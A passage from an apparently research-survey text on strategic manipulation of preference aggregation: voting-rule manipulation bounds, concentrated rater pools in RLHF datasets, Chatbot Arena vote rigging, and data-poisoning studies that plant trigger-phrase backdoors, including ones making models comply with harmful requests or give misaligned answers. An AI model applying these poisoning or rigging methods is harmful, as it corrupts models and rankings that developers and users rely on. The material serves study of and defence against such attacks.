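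Xia does not indicate how large the electorate must be or which case is most common. Some rules also fall outside the class. One of Xia's examples elects b over a only if b leads by at least k^γ votes, for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 3/4 and k = 10,000 evenly divided voters, b needs a lead of 1,000, which would require changing about 500 votes. Changing 34 votes would typically overturn a plain majority vote of that size. A developer could use such a rule to protect an existing policy from small blocs, but would then have to ignore modest majorities against it.

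Xia (2022), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, shows that for many common rules, when every ranking is equally likely, the chance that a bloc of B raters can succeed is of order B/√k until B reaches about √k, so each new member adds roughly the same amount to the chance. In the running example with 10,000 raters and a lean of 2/3, a bloc of 10 can switch the choice from a to b about 5% of the time, a bloc of 50 about 26%, and a bloc of 100 about 42%. If every lean is equally likely instead, a bloc of 100 has a chance of only about 0.7%.

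Electing the least popular candidate is much harder. Under plurality or the Borda count with m candidates, a bloc's chance of doing so is of order (B/√k)^(m − 1). With four candidates, doubling a small bloc therefore multiplies its chance by about eight.

These results depend on votes being independent. Xia also considers an adversary who can alter a fixed share of the votes after they are drawn, in whatever way most helps the manipulators. However small that share is, the chance that even a single voter can manipulate the result no longer shrinks as the electorate grows, because 1% of a large electorate is far more than √k votes and the adversary can turn an ordinary lead into a near-tie. A developer who relies on the √k results is therefore assuming that almost no raters copy one another or follow a common source.

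### The smallest bloc under points-based rules

Xia's theorems give orders of magnitude. Pritchard and Wilson's *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules* derives the constants for rules that award points by rank, again with every ranking equally likely. With 10,000 voters and three candidates, its formulas imply that the smallest successful bloc averages about 49 voters under plurality and 85 under the Borda count. With ten candidates, the averages are about 17 under plurality, 20 under Borda, and 28 under a rule that gives one point to each of a voter's top five candidates.

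Under nearly all these rules, some bloc can almost always manipulate a large election, while a single voter almost never can. Assuming that all rankings are equally likely makes blocs look especially powerful, because all candidates are then equally popular and every lead is small. Pritchard and Wilson themselves find this assumption unconvincing when there are many candidates.

Their formula for the Borda count is informative even without that assumption. With m candidates, a voter's first choice gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and the last gets none. The best recruit for a bloc is a voter who ranks the runner-up just above the winner. That voter's honest ballot gives the runner-up one more point than the winner. A false ballot with the runner-up first and the winner last gives the runner-up m − 1 more. Each such recruit therefore closes the gap by m − 2 points, and no recruit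 can close it by more. The bloc needs about

(winner's lead in points) / (m − 2)

members.

### How many honest votes is a lie worth?

Instead of lying, a voter who wants a different result could recruit like-minded people to vote honestly. Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, use this alternative to measure the power of a lie. A rule's manipulation leverage is the smallest number of extra copies of a voter's honest ballot that guarantees an outcome at least as good, for that voter, as the best lie. The guarantee must hold whatever the other voters report and however many more copies are added. Unlike a bound on the gain from lying, leverage doesn't depend on how strongly voters feel or what they believe about each other.

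The requirement about further copies matters because adding honest votes can elect a candidate those voters like less. In one example with 27 voters under instant runoff (the single transferable vote with one winner), adding 2 to 6 copies of a ballot elects that voter's second choice, adding 8 to 18 elects the last choice, and adding 20 or more elects the first.

Another of their examples has four candidates, here called W, X, Y and Z. With 101 voters, the honest rankings are:

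| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Voter 1 | W, X, Y, Z |
| Voter 2 | Z, W, X, Y |
| 25 others | X, Y, Z, W |
| 25 others | Y, Z, W, X |
| 49 others | Z, Y, X, W |

Under the Borda count, Z wins with 225 points to Y's 224, while X has 127 and W has 30. Voter 1 likes Z least. By reporting Y, W, X, Z, voter 1 gives Y three points instead of one, and Y wins by 226 to 225. Voter 1's honest ballot gives Y one point and Z none, so adding one copy of it to the original votes would produce a tie, and adding two would make Y win by the same margin as the lie.

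The same lie also works under instant runoff. If everyone is honest, W goes out first and voter 1's ballot passes to X. Y then goes out with 25 votes, all of which pass to Z, and Z wins. If voter 1 puts Y first, X goes out instead, its 25 votes pass to Y, and Y beats Z by 51 to 50. With up to 23 honest copies of voter 1, W still goes out first and Z still wins. With more, W survives longer, but X and Y are tied for last place. If the tie-break removes Y, Z ends up with 100 votes, so voter 1 needs 100 copies to be sure of an outcome at least as good as the lie achieves. In a similar electorate of 10,001, the lie would still be worth two votes under the Borda count, but up to 10,000 under instant runoff.

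Berker and colleagues find the same contrast in general:

| Rule | Manipulation leverage with k voters and m candidates |
|---|---|
| Borda count | m − 2 |
| Plurality | (k − 1)/2, rounded up |
| Instant runoff | k − 1 |
| Any Condorcet rule | at least (k − 1)/2 for odd k, about k/3 for even k |
| Any points rule that scores first and second place equally | infinite |

A Condorcet rule is one that always elects a candidate who beats every other head-to-head, if there is one.

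Leverage can be high because honest votes are weak, rather than because lies are especially powerful. Under plurality, a voter can decide a close race by abandoning a hopeless favourite. Adding honest copies of that voter's ballot helps only the favourite, who may need half the electorate to win. This is why the ordering differs from Carroll's, in which voters have more to gain from lying under the Borda count than under plurality. A lie is useful more often under the Borda count, but a few more voters with the same preferences can achieve the same result by voting honestly.

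Berker and colleagues prove that no rule has lower leverage than the Borda count among rules that treat voters equally, allow every candidate to win at some set of reports, and have leverage at most some K that doesn't depend on the size of the electorate. Any such K is at least m − 2.

The last step of the proof compares one false ballot with K + 1 honest ones, the voter's own and K copies. The proof finds a set of reports where all m candidates are on the verge of winning, and arranges the candidates in a circle. For each neighbouring pair, it measures how far each possible ballot shifts the balance between them. With suitable weights, the m shifts that any ballot causes add up to zero. Each pair has a gap between its largest and smallest shifts, and R is the smallest of these gaps. The proof then takes a ballot that lists the candidates in circular order, starting so that it agrees with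 the circle on every pair except the one with gap R, and compares it with its reverse. On each of those m − 1 pairs, the bound on leverage means that the two ballots' shifts differ by at least R/(K + 1). On the pair with gap R, they can differ by at most R in the opposite direction. Since the differences must add up to zero, (m − 1)R/(K + 1) ≤ R, and so K ≥ m − 2.

Welfare-maximising pooling uses weights instead of rankings, but we can count copies in the same way. A type 1 rater's lie is worth two honest copies, because it shifts the total lead by 1/2 and an honest report shifts it by 1/4. A rater with weights (1, 0.45) barely prefers b, so an honest report shifts the lead by only 0.025. Reporting (1, −1) is then worth 29 honest copies, and this number grows without limit as a rater's true preference approaches indifference. The Borda count avoids this because it gives even the faintest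 preference a whole point.

Leverage is also a bound on individual voters, not on groups. Copeland's method, a Condorcet rule, elects the candidate with the best record in head-to-head contests. Berker and colleagues construct a case in which two voters have nearly opposite rankings but both prefer a certain candidate to the winner. If both rank that candidate first, it wins. Adding honest copies of the pair, however many, would not make it win, because the two rankings cancel on almost every other comparison.

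### Reward models and the Borda count

These results are relevant to preference learning because a standard reward model implicitly uses the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled answers of different raters ranks outputs by their average chance of winning a comparison. A rater who ranks an output jth out of m prefers it to m − j others, and m − j is the output's Borda score from that rater.

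At the best fit, nudging one output's score up or down brings no improvement. The output's predicted win rate must therefore match its actual win rate, apart from a small correction. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the outputs in the same order as their actual win rates.

The theorem requires a fixed, finite list of outputs and unlimited data, with every pair equally likely to be compared. The reward model must be free to give each output any score, subject to a penalty on large scores (the source of the small correction), and must have no information about which rater gave which answer. In the example with 101 voters, a model trained this way would score Z highest, because Z wins 225 of its 303 comparisons and Y wins 224. Voter 1 could put Y on top by reversing two answers, Y versus W and Y versus X.

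This differs from welfare-maximising pooling, which averages raters' weights. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an output's Borda score is the average, across raters, of the share of outputs that each rater values less. A strong preference for one output over another therefore counts for more than a weak one only if the rater places other outputs between them. They imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. The fitted model would rank that information low, even though it matters a great deal to the students who need it. The model's ranking matches the ranking by average utility if raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every output.

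Real training departs from the conditions of the Borda result, so the result is best treated as an approximation. An and Du cite Dai and Fleisig's objection that elections have separate candidates, whereas a language model's outputs form a vast, structured space and the model changes as the developer collects data. A reward model also scores outputs by their shared features, so a false answer about one response affects the scores of similar ones. The Borda result is most accurate when raters compare a short list of responses.

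The length of that list determines the leverage. If raters compare four responses to a prompt, a lie is worth at most two honest votes. If the candidates are all the responses a model might give, m is astronomically large and the bound of m − 2 is too large to be reassuring. Berker and colleagues point out that plurality has lower leverage than the Borda count when candidates far outnumber voters, and they mention AI outputs as an example. With 10,000 raters, plurality has lower leverage once there are more than 5,002 candidates. But plurality would be a poor way to choose among so many responses, since nearly every rater might have a different favourite.

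However, a longer list hardly changes the size of the bloc needed. Suppose 10,000 raters each answer every comparison, and one output wins 60% of its comparisons while another wins 58%. Suppose also that plenty of raters rank the second output just above the first.

| Outputs | Liars needed to reverse the order | Extra honest raters needed instead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | just over 300 | just over 600 |
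| 1,000 | just over 200 | just over 199,800 |

With 1,000 outputs, about 2% of the raters can change the model by lying together, the same percentage as the gap in win rates. Each lie is worth many honest votes because an honest recruit ranks the two outputs next to each other and so barely affects the gap between them. If each rater answers only a random sample of the comparisons, liars and honest recruits lose influence in the same proportion, so on average a lie is still worth the same number of honest votes.

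## Which rater pools leave some raters with lasting influence?

The bounds that shrink as a pool grows are based on the number of raters, and they work only if every rater has equal influence, which is often not the case in real pools. Ordinary RLHF gives raters influence in proportion to the labels they supply, so if a few people supply most of the labels, thousands of occasional raters may barely reduce those few people's influence.

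### Weight instead of head count

Let wᵢ be rater i's share of the total weight, with all the shares adding up to 1. The pooled reward model uses the weighted mean of the reports, and a lie by rater i changes the score of policy π by

wᵢ · (θ′ᵢ − θᵢ) · φ(π)

The effect of a lie here depends only on the liar's own share of the labels. The worst lie therefore depends on the largest share, not the average, which is 1/k for any pool of k raters. The limit derived earlier from the work of Wojtowicz and colleagues also scales with the liar's share. A rater who supplies the same share of the labels on every question can gain at most 0.28 times that share by lying. That is about 0.00003 for one of 10,000 equal raters and 0.028 for a rater with a tenth of the labels.

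In the running example, suppose the two types have equal total weight. Honest reports put policy a ahead of policy b by 1/8, and a type 1 rater with share w who reports (1, −1) cuts that lead by w/2. Policy b therefore wins if w is more than 1/4. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of raters, so a type 1 rater with 30% of the weight can switch the policy in a pool of ten or ten million.

A common summary of how evenly a pool spreads its weight is the effective number of raters,

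kₑ = 1 / (w₁² + … + wₖ²)

A weighted average of independent reports varies by chance as much as a plain average of kₑ reports would. With equal weights, kₑ is k, the number of raters. If one rater has 30% of the weight and ten million others share the rest equally, kₑ is about 11.

The effective number limits the largest share only loosely:

1/kₑ ≤ largest share ≤ 1/√kₑ

The sum of squared shares is at most the largest share, because it is an average of the shares, and at least the square of the largest share, because that square is one of its terms. An effective number of 11 is therefore consistent with a largest share anywhere from 9% to 30%. In a pool of eleven equal raters split evenly by weight, nobody could switch the policy alone, while in the pool of ten million the heaviest rater could. To know how much damage one person can do, a developer needs the largest share as well as the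 effective number.

### Who supplies the labels

Early rater pools were small. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes a team of about 40 contractors. *WebGPT* (2021), about a model that answers questions by browsing the web, used 56 contractors, five of whom provided around half of the data. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, got about 80% of their data from roughly 20 crowdworkers.

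Some recent pools are much larger. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) releases Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in five countries. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents NVIDIA's dataset, collected from more than 6,400 raters. Others are small. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a dataset with 227 raters, and *The urban right to AI* (2026) reports 42,235 comparisons of images of public spaces by 18 people.

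| Pool | Raters | Largest suppliers | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | about 40 | no figures | at most about 40 |
| *WebGPT* | 56 | 5 supplied about half | at most 18 |
| Bai and colleagues | 115 | about 20 supplied about 80% | at most 31 |
| *The urban right to AI* | 18 | about 2,300 comparisons each on average | at most 18 |
| MultiPref | 227 | no figures | at most 227 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | nobody above about 0.4% | 450 to 3,603 |
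| HelpSteer3-Preference | over 6,400 | no figures | at most the number of raters |

The upper limits assume equal shares within each group, which gives the highest effective number consistent with the figures. The lower limit for Community Alignment comes from the median of 67 comparisons per rater and from its busiest rater, who completed 249 conversations of up to four comparisons each.

At least one of WebGPT's top five raters must have supplied about 10% of the data. Suppose that, in a pool with WebGPT's shares, a type 1 rater with a 10% share expects each of the others to be type 1 with probability 2/3. That rater has about a 20% chance of switching the policy by lying. The chance is below 1% for a rater with the same belief in a pool of 10,000 raters with equal shares.

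These are mostly research datasets. Lambert notes that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models. He adds that companies keep this work private, so outsiders can't check whether a model behaves as specified in the instructions given to its raters. He lists the minimum number of people needed to represent a population as an open question.

A small pool violates the assumption that k is large. A large pool in which a few raters supply many of the labels violates a different assumption, anonymity, because the outcome depends on who submitted which report. Azevedo and Budish show that this need not matter by extending strategyproofness in the large to rules that treat a fixed list of groups differently, such as buyers and sellers, provided that nobody can misstate their group. Their version draws everyone from one full-support distribution, so every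 group grows with the market. If 1% of raters always supply half the labels, each of them has 0.5% of the weight in a pool of 10,000 and 0.005% in a pool of a million. Their influence lasts only if their number stays fixed, as when the same five people do half the work no matter how many others join.

### Questions that few raters answer

A rater with a tiny share of all labels may be able to switch the policy when few comparisons involve warmth, as in the earlier case of 50 in a million. Suppose that 200 of a million comparisons involve responses that differ in warmth. Type 2 raters answered 100 of these, one type 1 rater answered 60, and other type 1 raters answered the remaining 40. The rater who answered 60 supplied 0.006% of all labels but 30% of those about warmth. Ignoring sampling error, that rater can lower the pooled weight on warmth from about 0.5 to about 0.2 by reporting (1,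 −1), which is enough for b to win.

Large-population results assume that the pool grows on every question. When it doesn't, some raters can keep their influence. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) describes a dataset on cultural values with 924 participants and 4,219 questions. It has 6,402 answers, or about 1.5 per question, so at least 48% of the questions had only one respondent. A reward model also learns from similar questions, so a lone respondent seldom has complete control, but the model may have little else to learn from on a subject unlike the rest.

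Languages that are rare in a dataset raise the same problem. Indonesian makes up 2.1% of the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference, or about 170 samples. The thousands of raters who judged English responses do little to limit the influence of someone who misreports what Indonesian speakers prefer.

Sometimes a subject is common but the responses hardly differ. Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked language models for sets of four responses to everyday prompts and checked which values the responses expressed. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a response that leaned towards traditional rather than secular values. When no response in a set expresses a value, a rater's choice among them gives almost no evidence of how much the rater cares about that value. The few raters who do see such a response then determine how the model treats the value. Asking a model to write four responses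 with diverse values raised the figure to 60%, so roughly four times as many comparisons would provide evidence about traditional values.

Indifference can also leave a pool with few raters who care much about which policy is chosen, as in the earlier examples where most raters valued both policies equally or cared less as their number grew.

### Weights that rise with accuracy

A developer may want to give some raters more weight than others. Coyne argues that when raters supply evidence about a difficult fact, developers should favour those with relevant expertise and may exclude the rest, but that when raters represent the public, developers should choose them at random or to mirror the population. Giving experts more weight makes sense in the first case, but it concentrates influence. If the weights depend on raters' answers, it also gives raters a new reason to misreport.

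Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, tackle that incentive. In their model, a platform asks N workers the same questions in each of T rounds. Every question has a right answer that the platform learns later, such as whether a road was congested. A worker privately believes that one response is correct with probability q, and reports a probability r that may differ from q. The platform trains its language model on the weighted average of the reports. Once it knows the right answers, it multiplies each worker's weight by

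1 − α · (the worker's average squared error in that round)

where α is a small positive number. Workers want as much total weight over the T rounds as they can get.

The expected squared error on a question is (r − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when r equals q. Because a worker's new weight falls linearly with the error, honesty also maximises the expected weight. Hedge, a popular alternative, shrinks weights exponentially with the error, so a worker who thinks a response is probably right gets more expected weight by overstating the probability.

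Hao and Duan also prove that the platform's total squared error exceeds that of the best single worker by at most

3 · √(T · ln N / 2)

With five workers and 500 rounds, that averages 0.12 per round on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee allows for some mistakes in checking the answers. If the platform misidentifies each right answer with probability at most ε, a worker's best report is within ε of the truth.

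In a simulation of the method with five workers, one of them much more accurate than the others, that worker's share of the weight rose from 20% to more than 90% over 500 rounds, which leaves an effective number of workers of at most about 1.2. A second experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, fine-tuned to tell whether radio channels were busy. Over 20 rounds with 20,000 training examples each, the method corrected more of the original model's errors than a median of the reports, Hedge or the other methods tested.

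This is a good result for questions with checkable answers, but it doesn't carry over to raters like type 1, who care about the policy and value weight only as a way to influence it. Such a rater could answer the checkable questions honestly until they held more than a quarter of the weight, then lie about warmth, where there is no right answer to check against. Newcomers would be slow to displace them. With five workers and 500 rounds, Hao and Duan's bound allows about 430 rounds for a newcomer to overtake an incumbent with ten times the weight, even if the newcomer's average squared error is 0.1 lower.

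Without right answers, a developer has to judge raters by some substitute. One common method estimates each worker's reliability from how well their answers fit everyone else's, and Hao and Duan prove that a worker can gain weight under it by siding with the majority. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, use a different substitute for ordinary users, who sometimes see two responses and click on the better one. They take one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Their formula for the probability that a user picks the stronger model's response is

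1/2 + η · (μ − 1/2)

where μ is the probability for a fully attentive user and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. They estimate η from each user's history and keep only the labels of attentive users.

The method should catch people who click at random. But a careful user who prefers the weaker model's style half the time produces the same statistics as a random clicker, so the filter would drop that user's labels too. A strategic user could pass the filter by favouring the stronger model on prompts they don't care about.

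Even simple data cleaning can increase one rater's influence. Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings per sample, on a scale from −3 to 3, and averaged only the three that agreed most with each other. This removes careless ratings, but on a contested question it makes a narrow majority look unanimous. If three raters give +2 and two give −2, the plain average is 0.4, while the filtered average is 2. If one of the three then switches to −2, the plain average falls by 0.8 and the filtered average by 4.

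### One source behind many labels

Raters who work for the same employer, follow the same instructions or belong to the same community may answer alike. This breaks the assumption of independent reports. If every pair of k equal raters has correlation ρ, their average varies by chance as much as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent raters. With a correlation of just 0.01, 10,000 raters are worth 99 independent ones, and no number of raters is worth more than 100.

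When a shared source correlates the raters' reports, each of the k raters still has weight 1/k. A rater who can't tell which way the source pushes the others is uncertain which way they lean, so the rater's chance of being pivotal falls at a rate of 1/k. Whoever controls the source has the influence that lasts as the pool grows.

An employer could have lasting influence through the raters it manages. Scale AI managed the raters for about 80% of the samples in HelpSteer3-Preference, and a second firm, Translated, managed the rest, so the effective number of employers is about 1.5. Scale AI's raters tended to call one response clearly better, while Translated's more often saw only a slight difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to make stronger judgements, though the prompts that Translated's raters judged may also have been easier.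 Where strength of preference counts, such training gives a firm's raters more influence than they would have from their numbers alone. In the running example, an employer with 80% of the weight and equal numbers of both types of rater could switch the policy by persuading fewer than two thirds of its type 1 raters to lie.

Whoever writes the instructions has similar power, and may be entitled to it. Coyne points out that small changes in wording can substantially change people's answers. In *WebGPT*, raters agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, about what one would expect if everyone applied the same guide. This agreement is a sign of success under the extension model, but under the authority model it could mean that the instructions had replaced the raters' own views.

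A single person may also open many accounts, which breaks the assumption of one report per person. If 10,000 honest raters are evenly split between the types, someone who adds 1,667 accounts that all report (1, −1) can make b win. Each false account shifts the total lead by 3/4, compared with 1/2 for an existing type 1 rater who starts lying, so the attacker needs fewer accounts than the 2,501 liars in the earlier bloc. A firm that pays its raters by the hour can check who they are, but a company that learns from ordinary users' clicks may find this harder.

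Influence is most concentrated when an AI does the grading. *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early example from Anthropic, used human labels to train for helpfulness and an AI's judgements to train for harmlessness. Wang and colleagues describe two later datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, in which GPT-4 replaced the human raters, so the effective number of raters is 1. If one AI supplies 80% of the labels, the effective number stays below 1.6 however many people supply the rest. Running the grader a thousand times doesn't help, because every copy has the same biases, such as GPT-4's tendency to prefer its own responses.

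An AI grader has no obvious reason to lie, and using one gives human raters little opportunity to gain by lying. But whoever chooses the grader and writes its instructions has lasting influence. AI grading can also enter a pool unnoticed when contractors have a chatbot do their work, as some OpenAI contractors did. Wang and colleagues prohibited their raters from using language models.

### What it costs to spread the weight

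A developer can limit the largest share by capping the number of labels per rater or by weighting raters equally, but both methods increase the standard error from label noise. The last column shows this error, relative to counting every label once, for a pool like WebGPT's, in which five raters supply 10% of the labels each and 51 others supply the rest in equal numbers.

| Method | Effective number | Largest share | Standard error |
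|---|---|---|---|
| Count every label once | 18 | 10% | 1.00 |
| Cap each rater at 2% of the original labels and discard the rest | 52 | 3.3% | 1.29 |
| Reach the same shares by down-weighting | 52 | 3.3% | 1.20 |
| Weight raters equally | 56 | 1.8% | 1.29 |

Discarding labels above the cap removes 40% of the data. Down-weighting the heavy raters' labels gives the same protection with less noise, but the developer must know who supplied each label. Zhang, Milli and colleagues note that the dataset from Bai and colleagues doesn't identify raters, so nobody who downloads it can reweight it this way.

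Whether the extra noise matters depends on why the developer uses raters. If they are interchangeable stand-ins for the designers, counting every label once is the most accurate method, and weighting raters equally gives protection but raises the standard error by 29%. If they are a sample of the public, error comes not only from label noise but also from the five busiest raters, who may have unusual tastes. Suppose raters' true weights on a feature have a standard deviation of 0.5, each comparison varies that feature by one unit, and busy raters are no different from the rest on average. With more than about 300 comparisons in total, weighting raters equally estimates the public's average more accurately than counting every label once, so a developer who wants to represent the public may not have to trade accuracy for protection.

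Neither method stops a person with many accounts, and both give people a reason to open more. A rater who reaches a cap on one account can continue on another.

Caps and equal weights also do little to limit a rater's influence on subjects with few labels, because a rater can stay under an overall cap and still supply most of the labels on a subject such as warmth. A developer can instead use stratified sampling, which sets a quota for each subject or group. Wang and colleagues sampled their multilingual prompts by language, but in proportion to each language's share of the source, so rare languages remained rare in the sample. Matching the number of Indonesian samples to that of Chinese, the most common language in that part of the dataset, would take about 2,300 more samples, or roughly 7,000 to 11,000 more ratings. With a fixed budget, those ratings would have to come from other subjects.

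Balancing the raters themselves can also exclude many of them. Community Alignment's subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity contain 2,215 of its 3,603 raters, so a developer who used only these would lose 39% of the pool. Adding raters to each prompt reduces each rater's influence more directly. In Community Alignment, at least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, whereas the dataset from Bai and colleagues has one rater per prompt. Even so, with ten equal raters, each still has a tenth of the weight on that prompt.

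Spreading a fixed number of labels over more raters leaves fewer from each. *ResponseRank*, which learns how strongly raters prefer one response to another, compares answers from the same rater, so it needs enough labels from each person. The median method of Kleine Buening and colleagues also needs enough labels per rater because it estimates each rater's weights separately. A developer who recruits many occasional raters to reduce the regular raters' influence may therefore have too few labels from each for these methods.

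## What do experiments show about a few raters moving a learned model?

In experiments, a small number of votes, ratings or training examples have had anywhere from almost no effect on a ranking or model to near-total control of it. The results vary partly because the experiments measure different things: the average effect of a vote, the effect of a vote when two options are nearly tied, or the effect of a few examples on inputs that hardly anyone else has covered. In all of them the researchers picked or simulated the bad votes, so the results show what a few raters could do but not how often real raters lie.

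### Rankings of language models

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask two anonymous language models a question and vote for the better answer. It ranks the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry score to each, much as a developer fits a reward model to comparisons of outputs. A high rank brings publicity, so the companies that make the models have a lot to gain from winning votes.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. They estimated the effect of each vote with a linear approximation, removed the most influential ones and refitted the scores to check. On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes put one version of GPT-4 ahead of another.

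| Ranking | Votes | Removals that changed the leader | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by an AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

This is a worst-case test of influence near a tie. The lead was easiest to overturn in the largest pool in the table and hardest in the smallest, because the leader's margin matters more than the number of votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench held up better because experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions. But MT-bench also compares only six models, which may have been further apart.

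Both of the votes removed from Chatbot Arena were upsets, in which the second-placed model had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. In a Bradley–Terry fit, a vote's pull on the scores is proportional to how surprising the result is. If the fitted scores give the favourite a 95% chance of winning, its win has a pull of 0.05 and a loss has a pull of 0.95, so one upset offsets 19 wins by the favourite. The two voters could also have changed the leader by voting the other way, since reversing a vote moves the scores further than removing it.

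Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated manipulation using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. In one run, about 27,000 ordinary new votes moved a model up one place, while rigged votes moved it up 15. Across several models, 20,000 rigged votes, a little over 1% of the total, gained about ten places. An attacker who voted strategically only when the target model appeared gained about four places. Votes on pairs that didn't include the target also helped, because all the scores are fitted together. A target that never appeared in the new votes still rose five or six places.

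Many of these runs started with a model in 92nd place, where neighbouring scores are presumably close together, so gaining ten places may take only a small change in score. Adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the attacker's gain by only about one place, but this is weak evidence that honest votes don't dilute an attack, since the additional votes enlarged the pool by only about 7%.

Careless voters seem to do less damage per vote than deliberate manipulators. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places in the ranking.

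Min and colleagues also tried discarding every vote against a model with more than a 70% predicted chance of winning. This reduced the attacker's gain from about ten places to six or seven, but it would also discard honest votes for the model expected to lose.

At a minute per vote, one person would need about eight weeks of full-time work to cast 20,000 votes. A company might well pay for that, but a visitor who mildly prefers one model would not bother. The simulations don't account for this time, so they show what a determined attacker can achieve, not what an ordinary voter would find worthwhile.

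### Altered feedback

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether a single ordinary user could use upvotes and downvotes to change how a model behaves, rather than where it ranks on a leaderboard. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 ratings, of which 10% rewarded a false claim or insecure code. Their main training method, KTO, adjusts the language model from such ratings without a separate reward model.

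Before training, the model picked a false description of an invented animal in 5% of two-choice questions. After training, it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on how the simulated user had worded the prompts. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions, the model produced the insecure code in 60% of its answers but mostly did not repeat the false facts. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were bad, false claims appeared in only 16% of open answers. With DPO, a method that learns from pairs of responses, the model chose the false claim in only about 11% of two-choice questions.

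Diluting the bad ratings did not remove their effect. With 100 bad ratings about financial news among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% with no bad ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback is "largely orthogonal" to the bad feedback and so can't cancel it. The ordinary ratings came from a general-purpose dataset, so the attacker supplied about 1% of all ratings but probably nearly all the ratings about these headlines. The experiment therefore tests influence on rare inputs, like the rarely rated subjects in the previous section. A direct test of dilution would add honest ratings of the same claims.

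Other studies give thresholds as percentages of the preference data, and these vary widely. *SAFER* (2025) cites one experiment that implanted hidden behaviour through DPO by altering 0.5% of the data, and another that manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of the labels. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites Rando and Tramèr's 2023 finding that altering less than about 5% of the preference data in RLHF failed to create a universal backdoor. A universal backdoor is a trigger that works across many kinds of request.

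The training method may explain part of this gap. DPO learns directly from the labels, whereas in RLHF an altered reward model still has to change the policy through reinforcement learning. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that the result in RLHF depends on the training algorithm, the kind of policy and the penalty for moving away from the reference model. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) found that altered preferences were hard to detect, but that they had less effect when the developer trained the reward model and the language model on separate data.

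### Does a larger dataset dilute bad examples?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of bad examples an attacker needs hardly grows with the dataset, so a percentage is not a useful measure of it. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added to the training data 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish.

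The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish after the trigger. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the bad documents made up 0.00016% of their training data. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, bad examples taught a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

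These experiments, too, test influence on rare inputs. The models behaved normally without the trigger. Presumably almost no clean text contained it, so the bad documents supplied nearly all the evidence about what should follow it, however large the dataset. Souly and colleagues altered training text and example answers, not preference labels. They did not test whether triggers learned from scratch survive later safety training. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a similar trigger.

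Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can strengthen the effect of bad examples. In one experiment, they told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German, and it still answered everyone in English. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and other users in English.

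| Behaviour tested in the presence of a trigger | Bad examples alone | Rate | Mixture with clean examples | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 5,000 | 0% | 5,000 bad, 100,000 clean | 72% |
| Adopting a 19th-century persona | 600 | 8% | 600 bad, 20,000 clean | 72% |
| Giving misaligned answers | 970 | 7% | 194 bad, 776 clean | 16% |
| Misreading images of other digits as 7 | 500 | 10% | 500 bad, 9,000 clean | 60% |

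In the third row, replacing four fifths of the bad examples with clean ones more than doubled the rate of misaligned answers. The bad examples showed a model gaming the criteria for simple tasks under an instruction to do so, and the test used other questions under the same instruction.

Clarke and colleagues explain these results with a small regression model. In the bad examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the fit can't tell which one goes with the unwanted behaviour, and it mostly attributes the behaviour to the task. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. In their model, the share of the behaviour that the trigger produces is

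L = 1 / (1 + c/n_bad + c/(t + q · n_clean))

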